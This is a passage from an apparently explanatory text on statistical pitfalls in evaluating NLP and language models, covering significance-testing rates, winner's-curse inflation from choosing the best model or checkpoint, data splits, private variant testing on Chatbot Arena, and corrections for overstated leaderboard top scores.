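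A copied score also reflects someone else's choice of which run to publish. But a rerun can be less fair to the method, because the researchers who invented it had good reason to get the best out of it, and someone who reruns it as a baseline may put in less effort. If papers published a system's outputs along with its score, later researchers could score those outputs with their own tools and run a paired test without training any systems. They still would not know whether the method or the training data made the difference.

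In 2019 and 2020, 38 of the 218 translation papers (17.4%) relied on BLEU alone, copied at least some scores, did not use SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems that used different data. Their conclusions may still be right, as Marie and colleagues acknowledge, but the comparisons do not establish them.

### How often do papers test for significance?

Researchers who have both systems' outputs can run a significance test with almost no effort, but many don't. Dror and colleagues checked the long papers at ACL 2017 and the 2017 papers in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL). Significance was reported in 63 of 180 experimental papers at ACL (35%) and 18 of 33 in TACL (55%). Of the 81 papers that reported it, 24 did not name the test, so readers could not judge whether it suited the data. Another six, all at ACL, used an unsuitable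 test.

The share of machine translation papers that reported a statistical significance test peaked at 65.0% in 2011 (26 of 40 papers) and fell sharply after 2016. Marie and colleagues marked a paper as having no test if it did not mention one, so they may have missed a few. They found that researchers mostly judged one system's lead over another by its size rather than by testing it.

One of their experiments shows that a large BLEU difference can be poor evidence that one system is better, because it can come from a single sentence. They replaced the last sentence of the Tohoku translations with a single token repeated 10,000 times and left the rest unchanged. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, a bigger gap than most papers report, yet the paired bootstrap found no significant difference. A little over a third of the bootstrap samples leave out any given sentence, and in the samples without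 the altered one, the original and altered translations score the same.

The broadest survey of this kind for large language models is *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024). It covers more than 2,000 works from 2020 to mid-2024 that study a language model and cite the GPT-3 paper or the GPT-4 report. In 57% of them, researchers claimed state-of-the-art results. Statistical tests matter most in these papers, because researchers are claiming a difference between systems, but only about a quarter of the papers contained them. That share was lower than among the other papers, and it declined between 2023 and 2024.

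De Wynter used GPT-4o to label the papers, and labelled a sample of 100 by hand for most criteria to check the model's accuracy. It was 93% for claims of state-of-the-art results, 89% (plus or minus nearly 7 points) for statistical tests, and 91.9% on average over all criteria. The model also often mistakenly inserted text about downloading the film *The Nun II* from Reddit.

GPT-4o was 89% accurate, so the true share could be well above or below the estimate of a quarter. If all the errors were tests that GPT-4o missed, the true share would be about 36%. If all were tests that it reported but the papers didn't contain, the share would be about 14%. De Wynter noticed that the model tended to miss relevant passages, which suggests that the true share is higher. But the instructions to GPT-4o gave Pearson correlation as an example of a significance test, so a paper could count as having a test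 because it correlated two metrics, even if it never tested whether its system's lead was due to chance.

The sample also favours prominent work, because de Wynter took the most-cited papers from two databases. Within the sample, citation patterns did not detectably differ between papers with and without statistical tests. Similarly, Magnusson and colleagues found that conference submissions with summary statistics had no visible advantage with reviewers.

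Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues cite a decline in statistical validation "in LLM evaluation papers" from 32.6% to 28.0%, which suggests that testing is becoming rarer. The numbers come from *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025), which looked at research on text generation posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2022 and 2024. This group of papers differs from "LLM evaluation papers" because it also includes papers that propose new ways of generating text, and it leaves out evaluations of language models on other kinds of task. The percentages also count papers that report confidence intervals, as well as those that report significance tests.

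Over the same period, the share of papers that evaluated their results without statistical inference rose from 57.3% to 61.5%. About a tenth of the papers in each year belong to neither group, presumably because they contain no evaluation. Among the rest, the share that used statistical inference fell from about 36% to 31%.

Garces Arias and colleagues give these percentages in their introduction to motivate a new statistical method, but don't report the number of papers or a margin of error there. With 500 papers in each year, the 95% confidence interval for the 4.6-point drop in significance testing would extend 5.7 points either way, so it would include no change. The drop would be statistically significant only with about 770 or more papers in each year.

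## What does choosing the best validation model do to the test score?

A significance test on the film reviews compares two models that have already been trained and chosen. The researchers trained 20 models with the new method and tested only the one with the highest validation score. Choosing the model this way inflates its validation score. Its test score is still a fair measurement of that one model, but the model is probably better than most that the method produces. If the researchers repeated the whole procedure, they could easily get a noticeably better or worse one.

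### The highest of 20 noisy scores

A model's true score is the accuracy it would have on unlimited reviews of the same kind. Its validation score is the true score plus noise, because a limited set of reviews contains slightly too many or too few of the ones the model gets wrong. This noise averages zero for a model picked in advance. But researchers who pick the model with the highest of 20 validation scores tend to get one that is both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to new reviews.

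The test score contains noise too. But the researchers chose the model without looking at the test set, so this noise is unrelated to their choice and still averages zero.

Suppose the true scores of the new method's models are normally distributed with a mean of 90.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the validation noise is normal and independent of them, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Variances of independent quantities add, so the validation scores have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best validation score is on average 1.87 × 0.5 = 0.93 points above the mean, or about 91.7.

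Only part of this lead is real, because true differences between the models account for 0.3² / 0.5² = 36% of the variance in validation scores. With normal distributions, a model that scores one point above the mean on validation has a true score about 0.36 points above it on average. The same proportion applies at any rank, so the winner's true score is on average 0.36 × 0.93 = 0.34 points above the mean, or about 91.1, and the other 0.6 points of its lead are luck.

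The researchers would publish a test score of about 91.1 on average. That score is correct for the model they chose, but it is 0.34 points higher than the 90.8 average of the method's models. If the baseline's models also average 90.8 and the baseline was trained only once, the new method will lead by about 0.34 points on average even though the two methods are equally good, which is most of the 0.4-point lead in the invented table.

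Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula. They studied systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the version that scores best on a small set of examples. Write σ for the standard deviation of the true scores, ν for that of the noise, and κ for the expected maximum of the draws in standard deviations (1.87 for 20 draws). Then, on average:

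- the winner's true lead over the mean is κσ² / √(σ² + ν²)
- the overstatement in its validation score is κν² / √(σ² + ν²)

The first line is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much of the selected parents' superiority their offspring will inherit. The true lead and the overstatement both grow slowly with the number of models, because κ is 1.16 for five models and 2.51 for 100. In the film-review example, going from five to 100 models raises the true lead from 0.21 to 0.45 points and the overstatement from 0.37 to 0.80.

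If the researchers could see the true scores, they would pick a model 1.87 × 0.3 = 0.56 points above the mean, so the noise lowers the true score of their chosen model by about 0.22 points. The effect is much larger in some settings. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI agents that build models for machine learning competitions, cites earlier experiments in which the agents' medal rates were 9 to 13 percentage points higher when the final submission was chosen by test score instead of validation score. With the same submissions, better validation could raise the medal rate by at most this much, and probably by less, because the submission with the best test score was also lucky on the test set.

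These are averages, and a single choice can turn out badly. In the example, the winner is worse than the method's average model about one time in ten. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for such failures in published hyperparameter searches, mostly on tables of data rather than text. In about 10% of the searches that had found a real improvement at some point, the configuration with the best validation score did worse on test data than the first one tried.

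### What a larger validation set changes

The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the validation set's size. All 20 models are scored on the same reviews, so only the noise that differs between models affects which one scores highest, and that noise is smaller than the binomial formula gives.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) derives an estimate of about e/(2n) for the variance of this noise in two-class tasks, where e is the method's error rate and n is the number of examples. The estimate assumes that the models are well calibrated as a group, so that among reviews that 70% of the models label as favourable, about 70% really are favourable. On 511 two-class image tasks, the estimate matched the measured variation almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

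At a 9% error rate, noise of 0.4 points corresponds to about 2,800 validation reviews. The next table repeats the calculation for other validation set sizes, again with 20 models and a true spread of 0.3 points.

| Validation reviews | Noise (points) | Winner's validation score above the mean | Winner's true score above the mean | Share of the lead that is real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 12 |
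| 2,800 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 36 |
| 11,250 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 69 |
| 45,000 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 90 |

As the validation set grows, the selected model's validation score falls while its true score rises. A researcher who judges a tuning procedure by its best validation score would therefore think the smallest validation set worked best.

Hu and Tang saw this overstatement in experiments whose design they had fixed in advance. Their systems started from a one-sentence instruction and rewrote it for up to 20 rounds. When the systems used 16 examples to choose between versions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those examples than on 600 held-out ones, depending on the task and model. With 256 examples, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These systems reuse the same examples in every round, so luck can build up across rounds, which the formula for a single choice does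 not cover.

The larger set did not always lead to better instructions. More examples make it easier to recognise a better instruction, but only if the system has written one. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by the kind of answer they need, the real gain of the smaller of two models rose from 13.7 points with 16 examples to 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance, and no version of the system gained more than 3.1 points.

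In almost every training run, researchers fine-tuning a language model save copies of it, called checkpoints, and later choose which one to keep. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), examines this choice in 75 completed runs. Chang and colleagues split the test questions into random halves and picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

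They then varied the size of a separate validation set for 60 runs on mathematics. Choosing by accuracy on slightly over 300 examples instead of 32 raised test accuracy by 0.32 points. Even with the larger set, the chosen checkpoints were only 0.01 points better than the last ones (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.35), so choosing with 32 examples gave models about 0.3 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. In the film-review example, choosing cannot do harm on average, because there is no reason beforehand to prefer any of the 20 models. But the last checkpoint has the advantage of the most training, and a noisy choice can replace it with a worse one.

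Choosing also gains little if the models hardly differ in true quality, however large the validation set is. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, the paraphrase task on which Dodge and colleagues had run BERT 625 times. To separate true differences from noise, Jordan recorded how often the models got each test example wrong. If errors on different examples are independent, these rates determine how much the total scores should vary by chance, and any further variation reflects true differences between the models.

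| Model | Standard deviation of test scores | Estimated standard deviation of true scores |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The 15% of BERT-Base runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so training the model many times and keeping the best run barely improves the test score. For BERT-Large, most of the spread between runs reflects real differences in quality. Its training is unstable, and test accuracy can differ by more than 15 points between runs. Validation scores can at least be used to identify the runs that went wrong.

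Researchers with little data cannot simply enlarge the validation set, because that would leave fewer examples for training. They can instead use cross-validation, splitting the data into, say, five parts, training five times with a different part held out each time, and averaging the five scores. Schneider and colleagues found that repeating this procedure five times with different splits made poor choices rarer and less harmful than using a single held-out set did. But this takes 25 training runs per configuration, which is rarely practical for a large neural network.

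### One method compared with itself

Reimers and Gurevych measured how often the standard procedure shows one method to be better when the two are identical. They used seven tasks in which a network labels the words of a sentence, for example by marking the names of people and places. For each task they trained 100,000 BiLSTM-CRF models, which read a sentence in both directions and choose labels for the whole sentence together. The models differed only in their random seed. They randomly assigned half to "approach A" and half to "approach Ã", so both approaches were the same method.

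In the first comparison, they paired single models from A with single models from Ã, giving 50,000 pairs per task. In the second, they followed the standard procedure by dividing each half into 1,000 groups of 50, taking the model with the best validation score from each group, and comparing the selected models from A with those from Ã. They tested every pair with a bootstrap and counted results with p < 0.05 as significant.

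| Task | Significant, single runs (%) | Significant, best of 50 (%) | Rank correlation of validation and test scores | F1 gap at the edge of significance | 95th percentile of F1 gaps, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (ACE 2005) | 29.0 | 24.9 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5 | 29.1 | 0.24 | 1.97 | 3.73 |
| Phrase chunking (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4 | 15.8 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
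| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0 | 21.7 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2 | 25.7 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| German names (GermEval 2014) | 26.8 | 16.7 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7 | 9.4 | −0.02 | 1.19 | 1.41 |

(The gap at the edge of significance is the average gap among pairs with a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05.)

Anyone who treats these p-values as evidence about methods would expect about 5% of the comparisons to be significant. For single runs, the rate was between 10.7% and 34.5%. Choosing the best of 50 runs lowered the rate on every task, presumably in part because it excludes failed runs, but the rate was still between 9.4% and 29.1%.

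Choosing helped so little because the validation and test sets ranked the models differently. The highest rank correlation between them was 0.42, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Noise alone can produce correlations this low. The film-review example would give about 0.36 if the test noise were also 0.4 points. For English names, 95% of the pairs of winners had validation scores within 0.27 F1 points of each other, but their test scores could be up to 0.67 apart. On the ACE 2005 events task, one pair of winners differed by 7.98 points on the test set.

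TempEval 3 has the lowest correlation but also the fewest significant results, because a gap between winners has to be about 1.19 points to be significant there, and few gaps are that large. The rate of significant results depends on how the gaps compare with the gap needed for significance. If the gaps for English names follow a normal distribution with 95% of them below 0.67 points, about 22% will exceed the required 0.42, almost exactly the rate in the experiment. The same rough calculation comes within about three percentage points of the actual rate for all seven tasks.

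Even TempEval 3 may be above 5% for another reason. The version of the bootstrap that Reimers and Gurevych used is normally one-sided, and tests whether the model in front is better. If they applied it to whichever model was ahead, equally good models would differ significantly in about 10% of cases. That would account for TempEval 3, but not for the 16% to 29% on the other six tasks.

### Why the rate stops falling as researchers try more models

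Reimers and Gurevych repeated the experiment for English names, varying the number of models per group. The share of significant results fell at first, then leveled off after about 40 to 50 models. It was still 21.1% with 100 models.

The film-review example has the same limit. As researchers try more models, the winners' validation scores vary less from one repetition to the next, but two models with the same validation score can still have different true scores. Validation scores account for 36% of the variance in true scores, and the remaining 64% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3 × √0.64 = 0.24 points. The standard deviation of the true scores is 0.30 for single runs and about 0.26 for winners among 20, and it would not fall below 0.24 however many models researchers trained per group.

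The gap needed for significance also stays nearly constant, since it depends mainly on the size of the test set and on how often the two models disagree. Because neither the spread nor this gap changes much, the rate must level off. A larger validation set would lower the limit. With 11,250 reviews instead of 2,800, the remaining standard deviation would be 0.17 points instead of 0.24.

### Two models with equal validation scores

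Reimers and Gurevych also give a general argument. They write each model's validation score as its true score plus one random error, and its test score as the same true score plus another. They then imagine two models from method A:

| Model | True score | Validation error | Validation score | Test error | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 80 | −2 | 78 | +1 | 81 |
| A₂ | 76 | +2 | 78 | −1 | 75 |

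Researchers who see only the validation scores have no reason to prefer either model. Suppose the best model from a rival method B scores 79 on the test set. If the researchers happen to keep A₁, they will find that A beats B by two points. If they keep A₂, they will find that B beats A by four. With a large enough test set, both results could be significant. (The paper describes A₁ as significantly lower than its rival at this point, which must be a slip, since 81 is higher than 79.)

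Four points of the six-point gap between A₁ and A₂ on the test set come from the difference in their true scores, which the validation errors exactly offset. The other two come from the test errors. A significance test guards only against the test errors, since A₁ really is four points better than A₂ and would stay better on any amount of new data.

So researchers can draw the wrong conclusion about the methods even when the test result is correct for A₁ and the rival model. They treat A₁ as what method A produces, but the same procedure could just as well have produced A₂.

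Reimers and Gurevych estimated how much the test scores of two models with equal validation scores can differ. They predicted test scores from validation scores by linear regression and measured how much the test scores scattered around the prediction. They report that in 95% of cases the two test scores differ by at most 0.69 F1 points for English names and 3.68 for ACE 2005 events. These limits are slightly too low because the calculation includes only cases where both models are far from the prediction, in opposite directions. The gap can also be large when one model is very far from the prediction and the other is close. If the scatter is normally distributed, the correct 95% limits are about 14% higher, or 0.79 points for English names.

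The argument also applies to methods with deterministic training, if tuning counts as part of the method. Two configurations of such a method can have equal validation scores but very different test scores, and which one the researchers keep depends on chance.

### How strong is the conclusion?

Reimers and Gurevych conclude that comparing the best models cannot in general show which method is better, whatever the task or significance test. Their example proves that a significant result can mislead, and their experiment shows how often this happens when the methods are identical. Neither shows that the comparison is uninformative when the methods differ a lot.

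On the English names task, comparing one winner from each method detects large differences much more reliably than small ones. Chance gaps between winners have a standard deviation of about 0.34 points, and a gap of about 0.42 points is significant. Suppose method A's winners are 0.2 points better on average than method B's, and equally variable. Researchers comparing one winner from each will find a significant lead for A about 26% of the time and for B about 3.5% of the time. If A's winners are a full point better on average, the researchers will find a significant lead for A about 95% of the time and almost never for B.

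A published gap much larger than 0.67 points on this task is therefore evidence about the methods. The largest chance gap among the 1,000 pairs of winners was 1.12 points, so a two-point lead would be hard to attribute to seeds. But the 0.67 applies to one network on one dataset, with 50 tries on each side, and Reimers and Gurevych note that it depends on the method and the task. A method whose training is less stable could produce larger chance gaps, and readers of a paper with one score per method can't tell whether it does.

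Evidence from outside NLP also suggests that large validation gains are much more reliable than small ones. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) studied updates to prediction models on tabular and clinical data, and counted an update as a false improvement if it did no better than the old model on data held out from the start. Depending on the collection of datasets, 38% to 64% of updates that gained up to half a point on validation data were false improvements, compared with 0% to 4% of those that gained more than two points. The exact thresholds would differ for language tasks, because they depend on validation set size and how much the candidates vary.

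None of this is a problem for someone who only wants the better of two models, like the instrument maker in Dietterich's example. For claims about methods, Reimers and Gurevych recommend comparing the scores of many runs instead of the best one. They also recommend a validation set about as large as the test set until someone studies the question more closely. Researchers often make the validation set much smaller to save data for training, which leaves them little basis for choosing the model for their published comparison.

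### One validation set for two choices

Researchers who train neural networks usually use the same validation set to make more than one choice. They score the model on it after each epoch (one pass over the training data) and keep the version that scored best. They then use the same set to compare variants of their method.

Van der Goot (2021) points out in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* that this makes the second comparison unreliable. Each variant's validation score is the highest of several, so it is probably too high even before researchers compare variants. If each of 20 runs has ten epochs, the winner has the highest of 200 scores. The expected maximum of 200 independent draws is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.87 for 20 draws. Scores from the same run resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller.

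Researchers who notice that their validation scores are too high may start comparing variants on the test set instead. Van der Goot took 100 random papers from each of two ACL meetings and counted the new models evaluated on test data in each paper, excluding baselines and repeated seeds. Half of the 2010 papers had fewer than four such models, compared with only a quarter of the 2020 papers. The count does not show why the number rose, and cheaper computing may have contributed, but each extra model makes it more likely that the best test score is partly luck.

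As a remedy, van der Goot proposes a fourth data split, called the tune split. Researchers would use it to pick the best epoch of each run, use the validation set to compare variants, and keep the test set to confirm the main result.

A case study compared this arrangement with the usual one for two parsers, programs that analyze the grammatical structure of sentences, on datasets in nine languages. The two arrangements led to different hyperparameters on all nine datasets for one parser and on six for the other, but none of the differences in test score was significant. The paper concludes that there was a clear improvement for one parser, but its results do not support this, since the average test score with the tune split was about 0.1 points lower for both parsers.

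The tune split had a clearer effect on the validation scores. Under the usual arrangement, the parsers' test scores were on average 0.8 and 0.9 points lower than their validation scores. With a tune split, they were 0.5 and 1.4 points higher. Van der Goot mentions another cause for part of this reversal. In the new arrangement, the final models also trained on the tune split before the test, so they had learned from more data than the models scored on the validation set.

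Because of this last step, the fourth split takes examples away from training only while the researchers are tuning. Even that can matter on small datasets. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study of 118 datasets in which setting aside extra data for the final choice gave worse models, because less data was left for the search.

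## What happens when the published score is also the one used for selection?

The film-review researchers chose the best of 20 models by validation score and published its test score, so luck in the validation scores did not inflate the published result. If they had instead scored all 20 models on the test set and published the highest score, then with the same figures as before, they would have published about 91.7 on average instead of 91.1.

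That is 0.93 points above the method's average, of which 0.34 are a real advantage of the selected model and 0.59 are luck. Someone who wants to use the model should subtract only the 0.59 points, but a comparison of the method with a baseline that had a single try should subtract all 0.93, because selection didn't raise the baseline's score.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β and assumes that model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)). They then rescale the strengths into points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of the votes between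 them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) found that some companies tested several unreleased variants of a model on the site at once, under code names, and could then publish just one of the scores. To count the variants, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 pairings and asked the models who had trained them. From January to March 2025, they traced 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's 27 appeared shortly before it released Llama 4, and it had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. The script could not trace 14 other private models, so the true counts may be higher. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and the study grew out of the company's experience submitting them.

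Singh and colleagues prove that the highest of several scores is higher on average than a single score whenever the scores vary, whether because the variants differ in quality or because of noise. To estimate the gain, they simulated variants of a model family with an average score of 1,200. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points above what a single submission would get. The paper's summary of the same simulation instead reports a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants.

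The size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ. If their measured scores are roughly normally distributed, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 100 points from ten variants implies about 65. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of the companies' private variants, so they could not check which spread is more realistic.

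They did run two small tests on the live site. In the first, they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operators. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In the second, they submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal evaluations. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and two copies of one model would differ by about 12 points on average. The 17-point gap is therefore unremarkable, but anyone who could discard the lower score would still have gained four places. The intervals of the two larger models barely overlap, so some of their 38-point gap is probably a real difference in how much voters like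 them.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar result. For a model that wins about half its votes, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average.

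This figure is much lower than 50 mainly because it counts something else. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the simulation, describes an experiment with 50 identical submissions, where any gain must be noise. The note objects that Singh and colleagues mixed this noise with real differences between variants, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. It also criticises the simulation for drawing scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary variance. Their paper now describes simulated votes instead, so this criticism seems to refer to an earlier version.

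The two estimates are compatible. If the measured scores of 20 variants have a standard deviation of 27 points and the noise is between 6 and 11 points, only about 3 to 8 points of the 50-point gain are noise, and the rest reflects real differences between the variants. On those assumptions, LMArena is right that the published score describes the chosen variant fairly well. Singh and colleagues are also right that the competition between companies is uneven. In one of their simulations, a company with the weaker family of models ranks higher because it can pick from several variants while its rival submits one.

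"Real" here means only that Arena's voters prefer the variant. Singh and colleagues note that a developer often has several candidates of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks. If the company picks the one with the highest Arena score, users with other needs may gain nothing.

LMArena also argues that the noise fades after release as new votes accumulate. If the score pools old and new votes, the overstatement halves once the model has collected as many new votes as it had when its developer chose it. LMArena planned to label a model's score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. New votes would not remove the part of the gain that comes from having more variants to choose from.

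The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test models privately. LMArena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that every developer can submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

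### Leaderboards where nobody hides a score

A leaderboard can overstate its top score even if every developer submits only one model and the operators publish every result, because the model in first place is usually both good and lucky on that benchmark's tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks from five families. SWE-bench tests models on fixing software problems, and Tau2-Bench tests them on customer-service scenarios. LiveBench covers coding, language and following instructions, while AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench use a language model to judge answers. The table shows seven of the 14 benchmarks.

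| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Estimated overstatement (points) | Models in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.9 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.1 | 5 |
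| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.9 | 19 |

(Models in the leading group have ranges of plausible ranks that share at least one position.)

Across all 14 benchmarks, the estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven exceed one point. The two largest come from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The estimates also depend on how close the top models' scores are. Tau2 Telecom and Tau2 Retail have the same number of tasks and models, but the top model on Telecom is well ahead of the others, so luck had little influence on which model came first there.

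Two systems share the lead on SWE-bench Verified at 79.2%, a score that Xu and colleagues think is overstated by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the seven may have reflected real progress, but the size of the gain alone is weak evidence for it.

### How to correct a top score

Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's luck by repeating the selection on random samples of the tasks. Their program draws tasks from the benchmark with replacement and picks the model that ranks first on this sample. It then subtracts that model's score on the whole benchmark from its score on the sample, which shows how much the sample overstated the model's score. The program averages this difference over 5,000 samples, rescales it, and subtracts the result from the published top score.

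Each sample is smaller than the benchmark, for example 268 tasks instead of 500 on SWE-bench Verified. An ordinary bootstrap would draw all 500, but then if two models were equally good and one led by luck, the lucky one would win too many of the samples, and the correction would be too small. Smaller samples have more noise relative to the published gaps between models, so equally good models change places more often. The extra noise also makes each winner's luck larger than it would be on 500 tasks, so the program multiplies the average by √(268/500), or 0.73.

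This procedure works best for near-ties. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse model came first in 43.4% of the simulated benchmarks, and the winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average. The procedure reduced this overstatement to 0.22 points. When they raised the better model's accuracy to 60%, the true overstatement fell below 0.01 points, but the procedure still subtracted 0.18 points, so it can make a clear winner's score slightly too low.

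They also compared the procedure with the ordinary bootstrap, sample splitting and an empirical Bayes method, using 100 artificial benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified for which they knew the true scores. In sample splitting, half the tasks decide which model comes first and the other half provide its score. They averaged the drop from the first half to the second over 200 random splits, then multiplied it by √(1/2) because a half-size benchmark is noisier than the full one. The empirical Bayes method pulls every score towards the average by an amount estimated from the spread of all the scores.

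| Correction | Average overstatement left (points) | Typical error of the winner's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Samples smaller than the benchmark | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

(The typical error is the root mean squared error, which also includes random error that averages out to zero.)

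Sample splitting removes almost all the average overstatement, but its correction varies more between benchmarks, which cancels the advantage. Empirical Bayes removes little, presumably because the 173 models differ so much overall that the method treats most of the top model's lead as real. The last column matters more to someone reading a single leaderboard. Even the best correction leaves a typical error of about 1.5 points, because it removes winners' average luck and cannot determine how lucky a particular winner was.

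This correction requires each model's result on each task, which copied baseline scores do not provide. It also covers only the models on the leaderboard. If a developer tried 20 variants on the benchmark and submitted the best, the other 19 are missing from the data, so the program cannot account for the luck in choosing among them. Adding tasks would reduce both kinds of overstatement, but slowly. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected overstatement of its top score to half a point.

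### Selecting again and again on the same examples

In the cases so far, selection happens once. Hu and Tang's self-rewriting systems select in every round and keep a new instruction only if it scores better than the current one. Their formula for how much the winner's score overstates its performance covers one such choice on fresh examples, before the system decides whether to keep the winner.

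Rejecting candidates adds to the problem. Suppose a rewrite makes the instruction worse by one standard deviation of the noise. Its measured effect is correct on average, but the system keeps the rewrite only when noise raises its score by more than the harm lowers it. When the system does keep it, the measured effect is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high. Such cases are common, because after the first round only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments were real improvements.

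When the systems used 16 examples to choose instructions, the measured gains of those accepted in the first round were 9.1 points too high on average. Over rounds 11 to 20, the current instruction was overrated by an average of 13.6 points. The error accumulated, but much more slowly than if each round had added another nine points. One likely reason is that an instruction with a lucky score is hard to beat on the same examples. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though they did not isolate it from other causes. Lock-in would slow the growth of the error, but it might also make the systems reject real improvements.

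They found the same problem in GEPA, an existing tool that improves instructions by having a language model reflect on failures. When they started it from a program it had already optimised and gave it 16 validation examples, the validation score rose by 25.0 points on each of two tasks, but accuracy on 600 held-out examples rose by only 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Hu and Tang removed the average overstatement with a small separate test set. They scored the first and latest instructions on 64 examples that the system had never used for selection, which took a tenth of the resources used by the search. This also reduced the typical error of the estimated gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so detecting improvements of a few points requires several hundred fresh examples.

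### Why reused test sets did less harm than feared

Researchers have long worried that whole fields behave like these systems. Thousands of people tune their methods on the same public test set for years and publish what scores best, so some of the apparent progress could be luck. Two large studies from 2019 tested for this and found less of it than many had expected.

Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues examined over a hundred Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Entrants can submit many times and see their scores on a public part of the test data, but the organisers decide the final ranking on a private part. If entrants had adapted to the public part, their scores would have been clearly lower on the private part. The researchers found little evidence of substantial drops.

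*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but models that did better on the old images led by even more on the new ones. If the progress had come from years of reusing the same test sets, the later models' leads should have shrunk. The paper concludes that the new images were slightly harder and that the progress was real.

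Test set size explains part of the difference between these results and those of the self-improving systems. The next table shows how far the highest score among several equally good models would exceed their true accuracy of 75% if their errors were independent.

| Test examples | Noise (points) | Best of 20 models (points too high) | Best of 1,000 models (points too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.19 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
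| 2,500 | 0.87 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 1.94 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 6.12 | 11.4 | 19.8 |

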